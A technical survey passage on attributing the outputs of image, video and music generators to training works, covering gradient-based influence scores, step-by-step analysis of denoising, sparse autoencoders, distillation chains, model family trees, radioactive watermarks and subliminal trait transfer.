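For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, compression reduces the storage for 10,000 clips from about 52 terabytes to 20 megabytes, at four bytes per number. The first shortcut is the most worrying for tracing sources, because gradient products without curvature did badly in the image tests, and gradient cosines gave nearly identical rankings for every output in one part of the music generator.

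Clip length can also distort the scores. Before correction, their correlation with length was 0.78, so longer clips tended to rank higher regardless of content. Wu and colleagues reduced this correlation by 54% by converting all clips to 81 frames at 16 frames per second.

To test the rankings, they chose 50 query videos with clear examples of ten movements, such as rolling, bouncing and floating. Each training clip received a vote for every query video on which it scored above a cutoff. They then fine-tuned the generators on the 1,000 clips with the most votes, from a collection of 10,000. The table gives the resulting dynamic degree, an automatic measure of how much movement the generated videos contain, as a percentage.

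| Fine-tuning data | Wan2.1 (1.3 billion parameters) | Wan2.2 (5 billion) | LTX (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 42.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 10% | 41.3 | 41.6 | 37.8 |
| The 10% with the most movement | 40.1 | 44.9 | 39.6 |
| All clips | 42.0 | 45.3 | 38.9 |
| Top 10% without motion weights | 43.8 | 43.8 | 41.8 |
| Top 10% with Motive | 47.6 | 48.3 | 45.1 |

Motive did better than training on the whole collection or simply choosing clips with a lot of movement. It improved the amount of movement more than its smoothness, which stayed at 96.3% for Wan2.1 and rose from 97.5% to 97.6% for Wan2.2.

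Seventeen people also compared pairs of videos from 50 test cases. They preferred Motive's version to the original model's in 74.1% of comparisons and the original in 13.6%; the rest were ties. Motive won 46.9% of comparisons against the version without motion weights and lost 33.1%. The weights help, but much of the improvement over the original model comes from fine-tuning on clips that an ordinary gradient ranking would also have placed highly.

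These results support using Motive to choose training data, but they are weaker evidence that it can identify where a particular movement came from. Voting favours clips that score high for many different queries. That is sensible when building a training set, but in a trace it is a sign that the scores may not be specific to the movement being traced. The researchers also measured how much a model improved when clips were added, whereas a dispute depends on what the model would have produced without them. A removal test like those for images would fine-tune a generator without the top-ranked clips and check whether the movement disappears.

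## Following the decisions inside one generation

An investigator with the model and the seed can also examine a single generation to find when a feature of the output became fixed and which part of the network produced it. This can narrow a trace, because the works that influenced a picture's subject may have had their effect at different steps from those that influenced its style. Researchers often say that a model "decides" a feature at a certain step, meaning that almost every way of finishing the generation from that step leads to the same feature.

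### Layout first, detail later

The network estimates the clean picture at every denoising step, so an investigator can decode these estimates and watch the picture take shape. *CAST* (2026) measured how well the estimates matched the prompt in three image generators. The match improved steeply, then levelled off after about 11% of the process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev. By then, the estimates showed the main layout.

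Later steps can still change a feature that is visible in an early estimate. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt partway through generation to test how late a feature could still be added. For example, they switched from a prompt for a photo of a person to one for a photo of an old person, then had a vision-language model check whether the person in the finished picture was old. Repeating this with different seeds and switching points gives the probability that switching at a given step adds the feature.

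In tests of about 800 descriptions on five image generators, style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be in the prompt early in the process. Age and gender could usually wait until the middle, and accessories such as hats could wait even longer. In SDXL, adding an accessory still worked half the time with about 41% of the process left. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses a form of flow matching, needed about 53% left for the same success rate.

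The scene also affected how late an object could be added to the prompt. A baby could be added later in a playground than at a bus stop, and unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be in the prompt especially early. An investigator therefore has to test the specific prompt instead of relying on a general timetable.

### The restart test

In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) return to a saved intermediate state of a generation, finish it many times with the same prompt but fresh random noise, and count how many of the finished pictures have a given feature. If 30 of 100 pictures restarted from one step show a horse, and 90 of 100 restarted from a later step do, most of the decision happened between those two steps.

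They tried this on a picture of a horse from a CIFAR-10 model with 1,000 steps, numbered from 1,000 down to 0. The probability of a horse rose rapidly between about step 650 and step 500. They also found similar narrow windows in Stable Diffusion 2.

This version of the test needs the saved state and a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, because a deterministic sampler would finish the picture the same way every time. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, instead add noise to the finished picture and then denoise it. Their test works with either kind of sampler and doesn't need a record of the original generation, but it only shows which features survive a given amount of noise, not what happened during that generation. Li and Chen expect features to disappear at lower noise levels in their test, since the added noise can change them.

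They applied the test to 250 pictures of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1, using a scale of 500 timesteps on which higher numbers mean more noise. CLIP labelled each car's size, colour and background. Between timesteps 480 and 490, the share of pictures that kept their original background fell by 25%. The share that kept the car's original size fell by 15% between 470 and 490, and the share that kept its colour fell more gradually between 450 and 470. Generation runs from high noise to low, so this suggests that the background and size became fixed before the colour, all within the first tenth of the process.

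A second experiment used 200 portraits of laboratory technicians and a scale of 100 timesteps. Agreement on gender fell from over 80% to roughly 50% between timesteps 80 and 84, which places the decision in the first fifth of the process, earlier than in the prompt-switching test. The two results are compatible because a new prompt pushes the picture towards a particular feature, so it may overturn a choice that fresh noise alone would leave unchanged.

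### Why the windows are narrow

An ideal denoiser with four one-number images, −101, −99, 99 and 101, shows how such windows arise. Suppose the program adds noise to −101 and denoises the result:

| Noise level | Images that can come back |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −101 only |
| 10 | −101 or −99, about equally often |
| 1,000 | Any of the four |

Noise at level 10 hides the difference between −101 and −99 but not the much larger gap between the negative and positive images. During generation, the sign therefore becomes fixed as the noise falls from 1,000 to 10, and the exact image becomes fixed as the noise falls from 10 to 0.1. Li and Chen prove a similar result for data that forms well-separated groups. The stretch in which the group is fixed but the exact member is not gets longer as the gap between groups grows relative to the distances inside them.

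The proof doesn't cover features that vary continuously. Turning an orange car red or yellow should take less noise than turning it purple, so its colour has no single window.

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) extends the theory to models that predict tokens. For these models, the restart test means cutting off the end of a sequence and generating it again. If a story about a cat is cut before the cat first appears, the new version may be about a dog. With a token-based music model, an investigator could keep the first ten seconds of a track, generate the rest many times and count how often a certain melody returns.

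### Scoring training works for one step

Once the restart test has found the window for a feature, an investigator can score the training works for those steps alone. Georgiev and colleagues do this with TRAK. At step t, they take the model's estimate of the clean picture, x̂ₜ, and measure how well the model removes noise from it at that step's noise level, σₜ:

loss at step t = average of ‖ε − N(x̂ₜ + σₜε, σₜ, c)‖²

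TRAK then compares the gradient of this loss with each training work's gradient, which still averages over many noise levels. The score therefore estimates how training on the work as a whole affected the model's behaviour at step t.

For the horse picture, horses began to appear among the works with the highest positive scores around step 575, and also among those with the most negative scores after about step 500. By then, nearly every continuation was a horse, and the remaining steps could only change other features, such as its colour. A work with a strongly negative score at a late step may therefore have helped to produce the subject earlier. Adding up the scores for all steps would hide that earlier contribution.

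To check the scores, Georgiev and colleagues removed the 200, 500 or 1,000 training images that ranked highest at step 400 and retrained the model. They used the retrained model from step 400 to step 300, because replacing a single step might have too little effect to measure, and the original model for the rest. This changed the finished pictures more than removing the images most similar to the output by CLIP or pixel distance. In a test with random subsets, TRAK was the only method that predicted the effects of retraining throughout the process, although pixel similarity did almost as well at the early steps on CIFAR-10.

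When two features become fixed during the same steps, Georgiev and colleagues restrict the loss to part of the picture, such as the area around one object. The procedure takes a lot of computation because they average the scores over 100 models for CIFAR-10 and 50 for MS-COCO.

### Comparing how a feature develops

*Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (October 2026) follows one feature through several steps instead of scoring each step separately. Its method, CADT, runs the network twice on the same noisy picture with different labels, for example "red triangle" and "red circle". Only the shape in the label differs, so the difference in the network's internal activity is a response to the shape. CADT records how strong this response is in several layers and how its direction changes from step to step. It does the same for every training work and ranks the works by how closely their responses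 match this one, giving less weight to variation that is common across the training set.

In a simple test, the researchers trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it generate red triangles. CADT's top ten images were 92% triangles when they asked about shape and 94% red when they asked about colour. D-TRAK, which gives one ranking for the whole picture, identified red images almost perfectly, but only 1% of its top ten were triangles.

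The next table gives the share of the top five works that had the right label in harder tests. The ArtBench pictures showed a cat or a dog in one of five styles.

| Method | CIFAR-100, broad class | CIFAR-100, exact class | ArtBench, style | ArtBench, animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 41.4% | 15.3% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| D-TRAK | 45.3% | 18.5% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| DAS | 12.0% | 1.6% | 18.7% | 0.7% |
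| Stepwise TRAK | 10.8% | 2.0% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| CADT | 50.6% | 21.7% | 90.7% | 18.7% |

The ArtBench results come from only 30 pictures. The researchers suggest that CADT found fewer of the animals because Stable Diffusion had already learned cats and dogs before they fine-tuned it on the paintings.

These tests measure resemblance rather than influence. Someone could get a perfect score for style by sorting the paintings by their style labels, without using the generator. The comparison also favours CADT, because the researchers specified which feature to look for, whereas most of the other methods score the whole picture.

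A test with deliberately wrong labels comes closer to measuring influence. The researchers relabelled some animal photographs as plants, trained a model on them and checked whether attribution methods traced its generated "plants" to those photographs. The mislabelled animals made up 38% of the top five training images CADT identified, compared with 36% for D-TRAK. Replacing CADT's comparison formula with cosine similarity raised its share to 53%. The recorded responses therefore contain useful information, but the best way to compare them is unclear.

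Retraining gave some further support to CADT's rankings, since removing the highest-ranked works changed the retrained models more systematically than removing random works. But the researchers did not test whether a particular picture lost the feature CADT was tracing, and they acknowledge that matching internal responses does not measure the effect of leaving a work out of training.

CADT's rankings for shape and colour relied most on steps 300 to 100, whereas the horse in the earlier experiment became fixed between steps 650 and 500. The different models and data may explain this gap, but it may also be that two works are easiest to compare at different steps from those at which a feature is decided.

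### Linking prompt words to parts of the picture

The cross-attention layers connect the prompt to the picture by assigning every word a weight at each position in the picture. DAAM, a method by Tang and colleagues, uses these weights to draw a map for each word. For "a dog beside a red bicycle", the map for "dog" should be brightest where the dog appears.

Such a map shows where the network used a word, but not what the picture would look like without it. *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) tested the effect of words in Wan2.1, an openly released video generator. The researchers replaced the numbers that represent a verb with zeros in the cross-attention of all 30 blocks of the network, then scored how strongly the video still showed the movement. The table shows how far that score fell.

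| Verb | Fall in the movement score |
|---|---|
| Push | 1.53 |
| Bite | 1.07 |
| Kick | 0.72 |
| Headbutt | 0.56 |
| Slap | 0.42 |
| Punch | −0.10 |

Removing "punch" did not weaken the punching. The rest of the prompt may have implied the movement, or the text encoder may have already mixed the verb's meaning into the words around it. Either way, a bright map for "punch" would have been misleading.

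### Replacing activity inside the network

To find the layers that carry a feature, researchers can copy internal activity from one generation into another. Suppose one prompt is "a house in watercolour" and another is "a photograph of a house". The researcher generates both images from the same noise, then generates the photograph again, replacing one layer's activity with that layer's activity from the watercolour. If the result looks like a watercolour, that layer can carry the style. *FairFlow* (2026) describes early work of this kind by Basu and colleagues, who looked for visual attributes in both the text encoder and the denoising network. It also reports that only some layers in newer generators strongly affect how well the picture matches the prompt.

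The effects of changing different layers don't simply add up, so the effect of changing one layer alone doesn't measure that layer's share of the result. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) tried to remove concepts from a text-to-video model by changing its internal activity. Changing the best layer left the concept in 11.1% of the videos. Also changing the second-best layer left it in 13.9% to 30.1%, depending on the strength of the second change, and made the videos look worse.

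The network's dependence on the prompt also changes during generation. *DifFRACT* (2026) traced which internal features feed into others in FLUX.1-schnell, an image generator that needs only four steps. Across 20 prompt-feature pairs, each traced at all four steps, features from the prompt mattered most at the start and features from the emerging picture mattered most later. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the picture's share rose from 8.5% to 63.9%. By the late steps, much of the prompt's effect is already in the picture, so an investigator who examines only those steps could underestimate a word's role.

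### Reading activity with sparse autoencoders

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few features from a long list:

activity ≈ s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …, where most of the numbers s₁, s₂ and so on are zero

Each f is a fixed pattern of activity, and each s is the strength of that pattern at one position in the picture. The autoencoder learns the patterns by being trained to reproduce the network's activity with only a limited number of them at a time. People then look at the pictures in which a pattern is strongest and name it, for example "fur" or "brickwork".

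In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied this method to SDXL Turbo, an image generator that can produce a picture in a single step. They generated pictures from 1.5 million prompts and recorded what four of the network's 11 main transformer blocks added at each of 256 positions, which gave 384 million examples per block. Their best autoencoders had 5,120 features per block, of which up to 160 could be active at any position.

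They tested whether the features affect the picture by moving some from one generation to another. They generated a pig and a bunny from the same noise with otherwise identical prompts, then generated the bunny again while subtracting some of its features and adding some of the pig's. The resulting animal had traits of both. They repeated this for 296 pairs of prompts in nine categories, such as changing an object, a pose or a background. Changing features gave finer control than changing single units of the network or its unprocessed activity. One block had the most effect on objects and details, and another on colour, background and style.

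The autoencoders also worked on the four-step version of SDXL Turbo and on the original SDXL without further training. The active features settled quickly and then changed little from step to step. In a 2025 study cited in *DifFRACT*, Tinaz and colleagues used autoencoders to find that a picture's composition is set in the first steps and its style in the middle ones. But Sammani and colleagues found that style had to be in the prompt early. Reading a feature from the network's activity may give a different timing from testing whether a new prompt can still change it.

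*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder to remove a chosen concept from a video while it is being generated. The autoencoder has one part for the general scene and another for the concepts to be removed. Maps of the prompt's cross-attention show where a concept appears, and training penalises the scene part for reproducing anything there. The method then compares prompts with and without the concept to find the features that respond to it most, and suppresses them only in the places and steps where they are active.

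EraseSAE removed concepts 34.5% more accurately than the best earlier method, and its videos kept 8.3% more of their original structure. This shows that the features affect the generated videos. However, the researchers assigned part of the autoencoder to each concept in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that the video model itself keeps the concepts separate.

The same approach suits music models that predict tokens. An autoencoder could break down the model's activity at each token into features, which would tie a feature such as "distorted guitar" to a moment in the track. To check that label, a researcher would suppress the feature, regenerate the passage with the same seed and listen for whether the distorted guitar is gone.

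### Why the findings don't form a complete account

Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) trained simple predictors to read physical quantities from the activity of video generators. The predictors explained 41% to 81% of the variation in gravity from the activity for a single frame, but only 7% to 12% from the compressed frame itself, so the generators gather information about gravity from other frames. A researcher would have to change the activity to test whether the generators use that information to make objects fall.

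The features also depend on the autoencoder. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that an autoencoder is trained only to reproduce activity, so the way it measures errors determines which features it learns. Another autoencoder might split "fur" into several kinds or merge it with "grass". Two investigators could therefore list different features for the same generation, and both lists could pass a test by intervention.

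An autoencoder never reproduces the activity perfectly. Surkov and colleagues found that letting more features be active at once, or giving the autoencoder a longer list of features, always accounted for more of the activity. Whatever the autoencoder leaves out can still affect the picture. A feature that seems to have no source in one layer may come from this missing part, or from a layer that nobody examined.

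Even a perfect reconstruction would be too large to read as an explanation. With 160 active features at each of 256 positions, in four blocks and over four steps, one SDXL Turbo picture could involve

160 × 256 × 4 × 4 = 655,360

separate feature strengths, and seven of the 11 blocks would still be missing. Most of them have little effect alone, but together they can determine the picture. An intervention on one feature shows what that feature can do while all the others stay the same.

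Identifying a feature also does not identify a particular training work. An investigator can search for the training pictures in which the feature "impasto brushwork" is strongest, but the resulting list again shows only resemblance.

### When a language model writes the prompt

In many image products, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. For example, a user may type "a dog in a park", and the generator may receive a paragraph that specifies a golden retriever, evening light and a watercolour style. If an investigator reruns the generator with the user's original words, the picture will differ even with the right seed and settings, so the record of a generation must include the rewritten prompt.

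With that record, an investigator can test where a detail came from. To check whether the word "watercolour" in the rewritten prompt caused the style, the investigator can delete it and generate the picture again from the same noise. To find out whether the user's request made the word likely, the investigator can apply the restart test to the prompt by running the language model on that request many times. If "watercolour" appears in 90 of 100 rewritten prompts, the request nearly always leads to it, but if it appears in only three, it was mostly chance.

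Some products also display written reasoning, such as a plan for the composition, before they produce a picture. This text can mislead because it may describe something that had no effect on the picture or leave out something that did. A plan that mentions "the lighting of a Dutch interior" does not prove that Dutch paintings influenced the output, even if the lighting looks right.

An investigator can test the plan with the same kind of intervention, by changing one sentence, keeping everything else the same and generating the picture again. If the lighting stays the same without the sentence about Dutch interiors, that sentence wasn't needed for it. If the lighting changes, the sentence affected the picture, but the plan may still omit other causes. The test works only if the generator uses the displayed text. It proves nothing if the product shows a summary written for the user, or passes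 internal activity to the generator along with the text. Someone who sees only the finished picture and the displayed plan usually can't tell which of these arrangements the product uses.

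## Tracing works through models built with other models

Developers often use other models to build image, video and music generators. They train on synthetic data, which includes pictures, tracks and captions that earlier models produced, and they use automatic judges to guide later training. The attribution methods described so far score the works in a generator's own training set. When an earlier model produced those works, these methods can't identify the photographs or songs that the earlier model learned from.

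### Following one photograph

Suppose a developer trains image generator A on a photograph of a blue fishing boat, with a caption that names the photographer. A second developer generates 100,000 pictures with A, has a language model write captions for them, and trains generator B on the pictures and captions. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher).

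Someone with A's parameters and training set can estimate how much the photograph influenced A's pictures. They couldn't do this with B's training set, because even a perfect ranking of its images by influence would list only some of A's harbour scenes. A membership check would correctly report that B never trained on the photograph. The new captions remove another clue, because "a boat at a pier" doesn't name the photographer.

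B's developer then improves B with a reward model, a network that has learned from people's ratings to judge pictures. B generates pictures, the reward model scores them, and the program makes the better ones more likely. In its simplest form, each step is

θ ← θ + α × (score − average score) × ∇ log p(picture)

where θ stands for B's parameters, α sets the step size and p is the probability that B generates the picture. If two pictures score 0.8 and 0.4, the step favours the first, whatever the reason for its score. B's own pictures are the only training examples at this stage, so a ranking would list those. People may have rated the boat photograph when the reward model was learning, but a score of 0.8 carries no record of the ratings behind it.

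Finally, someone merges B with C, a copy of B that another person has fine-tuned on paintings. Merging averages the parameters of models with the same architecture:

merged parameters = (1 − w) × B's parameters + w × C's parameters

Merging involves no training, so it leaves no training log. It also violates the influence function's assumption that training has reached the lowest point of the loss. If B's loss is lowest where a parameter equals 1 and C's is lowest where it equals −1, merging the models with equal weight sets the parameter to 0, where neither loss is at its lowest.

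### Multiplying influence along the chain

The photograph can affect a picture y from B through any of the n pictures that A supplied. For small changes, its influence is therefore a sum:

influence on y ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

Here cᵢ is the photograph's effect on A's picture i, and dᵢ is how much y changes per unit of change in that picture. For real pictures, each cᵢ and dᵢ is a long list or table of numbers, but single numbers are enough to show the difficulty.

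If three pictures have c values of 0.10, −0.02 and 0.05 and d values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the total is 0.03 − 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.025. The output is most sensitive to the second picture, but the photograph affects it mainly through the first. An investigator who traced only the second picture back to A would get −0.01, which has the wrong sign.

If A had a large training set, attribution decay makes each c value small, although thousands of small effects in the same direction can add up. The reward stage and the merge multiply the result by further factors, each with its own error. If an investigator estimates three factors, each with an independent error of about 30%, their product has an error of √(1.09³ − 1), or about 54%. If each estimate has an 80% chance of having the right sign, the product has only a 61% chance. This matters because Mlodozeniec and colleagues found the signs of gradient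 scores unreliable even for a single model.

Filtering causes another kind of error. Suppose B's developer keeps only pictures that score at least 0.70 for quality. One of A's pictures scores 0.71, but without the boat photograph it would have scored 0.69 and been left out of B's training set. A gradient estimate misses this because it assumes that small changes have small effects.

The direct test would be to retrain A without the photograph, generate the 100,000 pictures again from the same noise, then caption and filter them, retrain B, and repeat the reward stage and the merge. Even one such test would take as much work as building the whole chain.

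Another approach takes fewer resources and works when the developer has kept records. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) describes it for models of tabular data that learn from synthetic tasks. The method first estimates which tasks influenced a behaviour, then looks up how a program generated those tasks. The researchers check the result by removing tasks and retraining.

If nobody recorded which source produced a training item, no score can identify that source. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) proves this by comparing two histories in which different sources led to the same training item, model and output. Without a record of the source, the stored data is identical in both cases, so any method must give the same answer for both.

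### Detecting training on another model's output

Investigators can often establish that B learned from A, even when they cannot trace the photograph. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed two tests for this in *Training Data Attribution*. The tests need only finished pictures from B, but they require full access to A and its training set. Both rely on memorisation. If A reproduces some of its training images when given their captions, a model trained on A's pictures may do the same.

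The first test selects 30 captions for which A comes closest to the original images, or adjusts captions until it does. It then gives them to both models and counts how often the two pictures are nearly the same, meaning that the distance between them is below a set limit. For six models fine-tuned on another model's pictures, 62% to 74% of the pairs were nearly the same, compared with 4% for a model that had not used such pictures. When only 30% of the 500 fine-tuning images came from A, the share was still above 60% with the adjusted captions.

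For the second test, Zhang and colleagues trained practice models with and without A's pictures, then trained a classifier to tell their outputs apart. The classifier was right 85% to 94% of the time. With a threshold set to flag 10% of innocent cases, it detected 74% to 87% of the cases where A's pictures had been used. The classifier's training and test pictures seem to have come from the same practice models, so it could be less accurate on an unfamiliar generator. A 10% false-positive rate is also high for an accusation.

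These tests could come close to tracing the boat photograph if A had memorised it and B also reproduced it from the original caption. B's output would then be a near-copy, and a photographer could look for one without knowing anything about A. For works that A did not memorise, the tests can only link the two models to each other.

When investigators have B's training set, they can look for A's pictures in it directly. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) reports a method that recognises nearly all the images from a given autoregressive model at a 1% false positive rate. In *Training Data Provenance Verification*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) report over 99% accuracy in detecting whether a model was trained on a generator's images, but they tested image classifiers, which label pictures rather than make them.

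### What distillation removes

In *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether the images used to train a teacher model can still be detected in a student model. They trained teachers on half of each of three collections: CIFAR-10, photographs of faces and photographs of animals. Each teacher generated 100,000 images, and the students learned to generate an image in a single step using only those.

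Three membership tests did better than chance on the teacher models but were close to guessing on the student models distilled from them. Changing the length of distillation or the batch size didn't make the tests work better on the students. A company that trained on disputed photographs could therefore evade these tests by releasing only a distilled model, a loophole the researchers call model laundering.

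The collection as a whole still left a trace. The students' pictures were closer to the teacher's training images than to the other half of the same collection. Li and colleagues measured this with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of pictures:

MMD² = average similarity within set 1 + average similarity within set 2 − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If the average similarity is 0.60 within each set and 0.55 between the disputed works and the student's pictures, MMD² is 0.10. If reference works that the teacher never used have an average similarity of 0.50 to the student's pictures, their MMD² is 0.20, so the disputed works are closer to the student's pictures. The test repeats this comparison on random subsets and measures how often the disputed works are closer.

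The test was right almost every time when all the disputed works came from the teacher's training set, and about 92% of the time when only 30% did. With just 600 disputed works and 1,200 reference works, accuracy fell to 83%. Li and colleagues say the test can't be used to settle a complaint about a single image. It might help a photographer with a large archive, but it can't show whether the teacher was trained on the boat photograph.

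The reference works must be of the same kind as the disputed ones, as with CDI, the test for an owner's whole collection. Li and colleagues ensured this by splitting each collection at random. A real archive could be closer than the reference works to the student's pictures simply because the teacher was trained on similar photographs by other people. The test also requires access to the student's internal workings, and the researchers have not tried it on large text-to-image models.

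### Reconstructing a family tree

Fine-tuning starts from an existing model's parameters, so the new model's parameters stay close to its parent's. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, used this similarity to reconstruct family trees of models without training data or documentation. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a public model repository, had no documentation of their origins.

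One method starts by measuring the distance between the parameters of each pair of models. In a tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of fine-tuning steps between the models. To find which model came first, the method uses kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis tends to rise during general training and fall during fine-tuning.

Suppose models X, Y and Z have kurtosis values of 9, 7 and 6. The distance is 1 from X to Y, 1 from Y to Z and 2 from X to Z. If Y and Z are fine-tuned models, X was most likely the parent of Y, and Y the parent of Z. For larger groups, a program searches for the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links where kurtosis changes in the wrong direction.

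The method can't connect B to A in the photograph's chain, because B received A's pictures, not its parameters. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that small differences between related models can also confuse such methods. The tree gives each model only one parent, but a merged model has at least two. However, *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Horwitz and colleagues recovered both parents of a merged model in a family of Stable Diffusion models.

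When the parameters are secret, investigators can compare pictures instead. In *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, Ha, Ding and colleagues send detailed prompts to a generator and compare the visual features of its pictures with those of pictures from known base models. They then use a statistical test to assess whether the generator is a fine-tuned version of one of those models.

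The method of Chen and colleagues works with pictures already in circulation, without sending any prompts. A network trained to recognise generated images converts each picture into a list of features. The method keeps the combinations of features that best separate known generators, then averages them over a set of pictures to form a fingerprint. The method then attributes the set to the base model with the nearest fingerprint. The table shows how often it chose the original base model for sets of 16 pictures.

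| Model or change | Sets traced to the original base |
|---|---|
| Eight close relatives, including light fine-tunes and merges | 551 of 576 |
| Five models fine-tuned heavily towards a style, such as anime | 1 of 360 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the decoder from version 2.1 | 0 of 24 |
| SDXL generating pictures at 512 pixels | 0 of 24 |
| SDXL, FLUX.1 or SD3.5 pictures passed through another family's autoencoder | 19 to 24 of 24 for each model |

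A fine-tuned model can lose its family fingerprint, and swapping a model's decoder can make its output match the wrong family. After such a swap, all 24 sets from Stable Diffusion 1.5 matched version 2.1. A shared design does not guarantee a shared fingerprint either. Playground v2 has the same architecture and autoencoder as SDXL, but its developer trained it from scratch. Its fingerprint was no closer to SDXL's than to those of older Stable Diffusion models.

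Chen and colleagues also examined merges of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DreamShaper-8, one of its fine-tuned descendants. When DreamShaper-8 made up 25%, 50% and 75% of the mixture, the merged models' fingerprints lay 14%, 29% and 47% of the way from Stable Diffusion 1.5's fingerprint to DreamShaper-8's. The fingerprints were in the right order, but dividing credit by their positions would give DreamShaper-8 too little.

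An investigator can use a family tree of models to decide which training sets to search. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, the boat photograph may have influenced B through A's parameters, even if B's training set contains no boats. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) found direct evidence of this inheritance in language models. A fine-tuned model kept some of its parent's improved fit to the parent's training examples.

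### Marks that reach the next model

An invisible mark in model A's pictures can reveal that model B learned from them, provided that B reproduces the mark in its own output. Researchers call such marks radioactive. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) found that existing marks vanished when both A and B were latent diffusion models, which work on compressed images. Detection in B's pictures was no better than chance, even after B had trained for 800 passes over a single marked image.

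Meintz and colleagues tested whether a mark could pass through two models in sequence, as in the boat photograph's chain. They marked every training image of a small diffusion model that works directly on pixels, then trained a second model on the first model's output. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected the mark in 82.5% of the first model's pictures and 82.2% of the second's. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the encoder removed the same mark before training began. A mark in one photograph would also be much harder to pass on than a mark in every training image.

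Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, later made a mark that survives when other latent diffusion models are fine-tuned on marked pictures. They add a fixed pattern to the original model's starting noise and train a detector to recognise its effect in finished pictures. They detected the mark in 52% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' output, depending on the model and type of fine-tuning. For autoregressive models, *BitMark* (2025) reports 99.7% detection after fine-tuning a second model of the same type.

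Such a mark identifies A as a source, but it doesn't show which works A learned from. It also has to be in the pictures before B's developer collects them, so it can't help with models that already exist.

### Repeated training and hidden traits

Generated pictures often end up on the web, where developers collect them to train new models. Kociszewski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this lowered the quality of generative models and amplified existing biases. The loss of quality is called "model collapse" in one of these studies.

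Sampling alone can make rare subjects disappear. Suppose one in 1,000 training images shows a rare kind of boat, and a model generates every subject at the same rate as in its training images. A set of 1,000 of its pictures has a 37% chance of containing no such boat. If each new model is trained only on 1,000 pictures from the previous one, the boat has about a 73% chance of disappearing within five generations. Once it disappears, it can't return unless someone adds new images, so the last model's output doesn't show that earlier models were trained on pictures of that boat.

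A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that shows no sign of it, an effect called subliminal learning. For example, a developer might tell a language model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers then names owls as its favourite animal more often. In most experiments, both models are language models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed between models in all eight new text tasks it tested. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a trait can reappear as a similar one, such as a preference for a different colour.

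*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect can reach generated images. The researchers used a model that processes both text and pictures and serves as the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image. They instructed a version of this model to love a certain animal, colour or style, then fine-tuned copies of the model on 100,000 number sequences from that version. They put these copies into the generator and left the rest of it unchanged.

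With a cat-loving source, the share of cats in pictures for the prompt "My favorite cute creature" rose by 8.9 percentage points. The effect on colours and art styles was less than one point. Students of a source that hated cats also produced more cats, so they mainly inherited the subject rather than the attitude to it. The researchers attribute much of the shift to a constant change that the fine-tuned encoder adds to every token. This change can affect the choice of animal, which depends on the whole prompt, but has little effect on a dress's colour, which depends mostly on the token for "dress".

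A search for similar training items can therefore miss a real influence, since nothing in the numbers resembles a cat. Amjith and colleagues could identify nearly every trait from the changes in the fine-tuned model's parameters, including traits that never appeared in pictures. But subliminal learning from numbers requires both models to start from the same base, and the experiment changed only the text encoder. The experiment doesn't show that a generator trained on another generator's pictures picks up hidden visual traits.

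There is also evidence, again only for text, that a teacher model's writing patterns can persist through a reward stage. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) identified the teachers of publicly released language models from recurring sentence patterns that appeared during distillation and persisted through later preference training and reinforcement learning.

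### When AI agents build the model

AI agents can choose training data, write training code and run experiments. If an agent rejects one picture collection, sets a quality cutoff for another and decides when to stop training, nobody may be able to explain those choices, and each can change which works influence the finished model. None of the studies of model lineage described above measured how much of this work agents had done, so the claim that agents make tracing harder is an inference. Identifying an agent's decisions in the making of a particular image, video or music model requires the developer's own records.

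Automation arguably makes tracing easier. People often forget why they discarded a folder of images, and few record the reason. An automated pipeline can save every command, file version, prompt and result. If the developer has kept the agent and its instructions, an investigator can also have the agent repeat a decision many times, as in the restart test, to see whether it was mostly due to chance.

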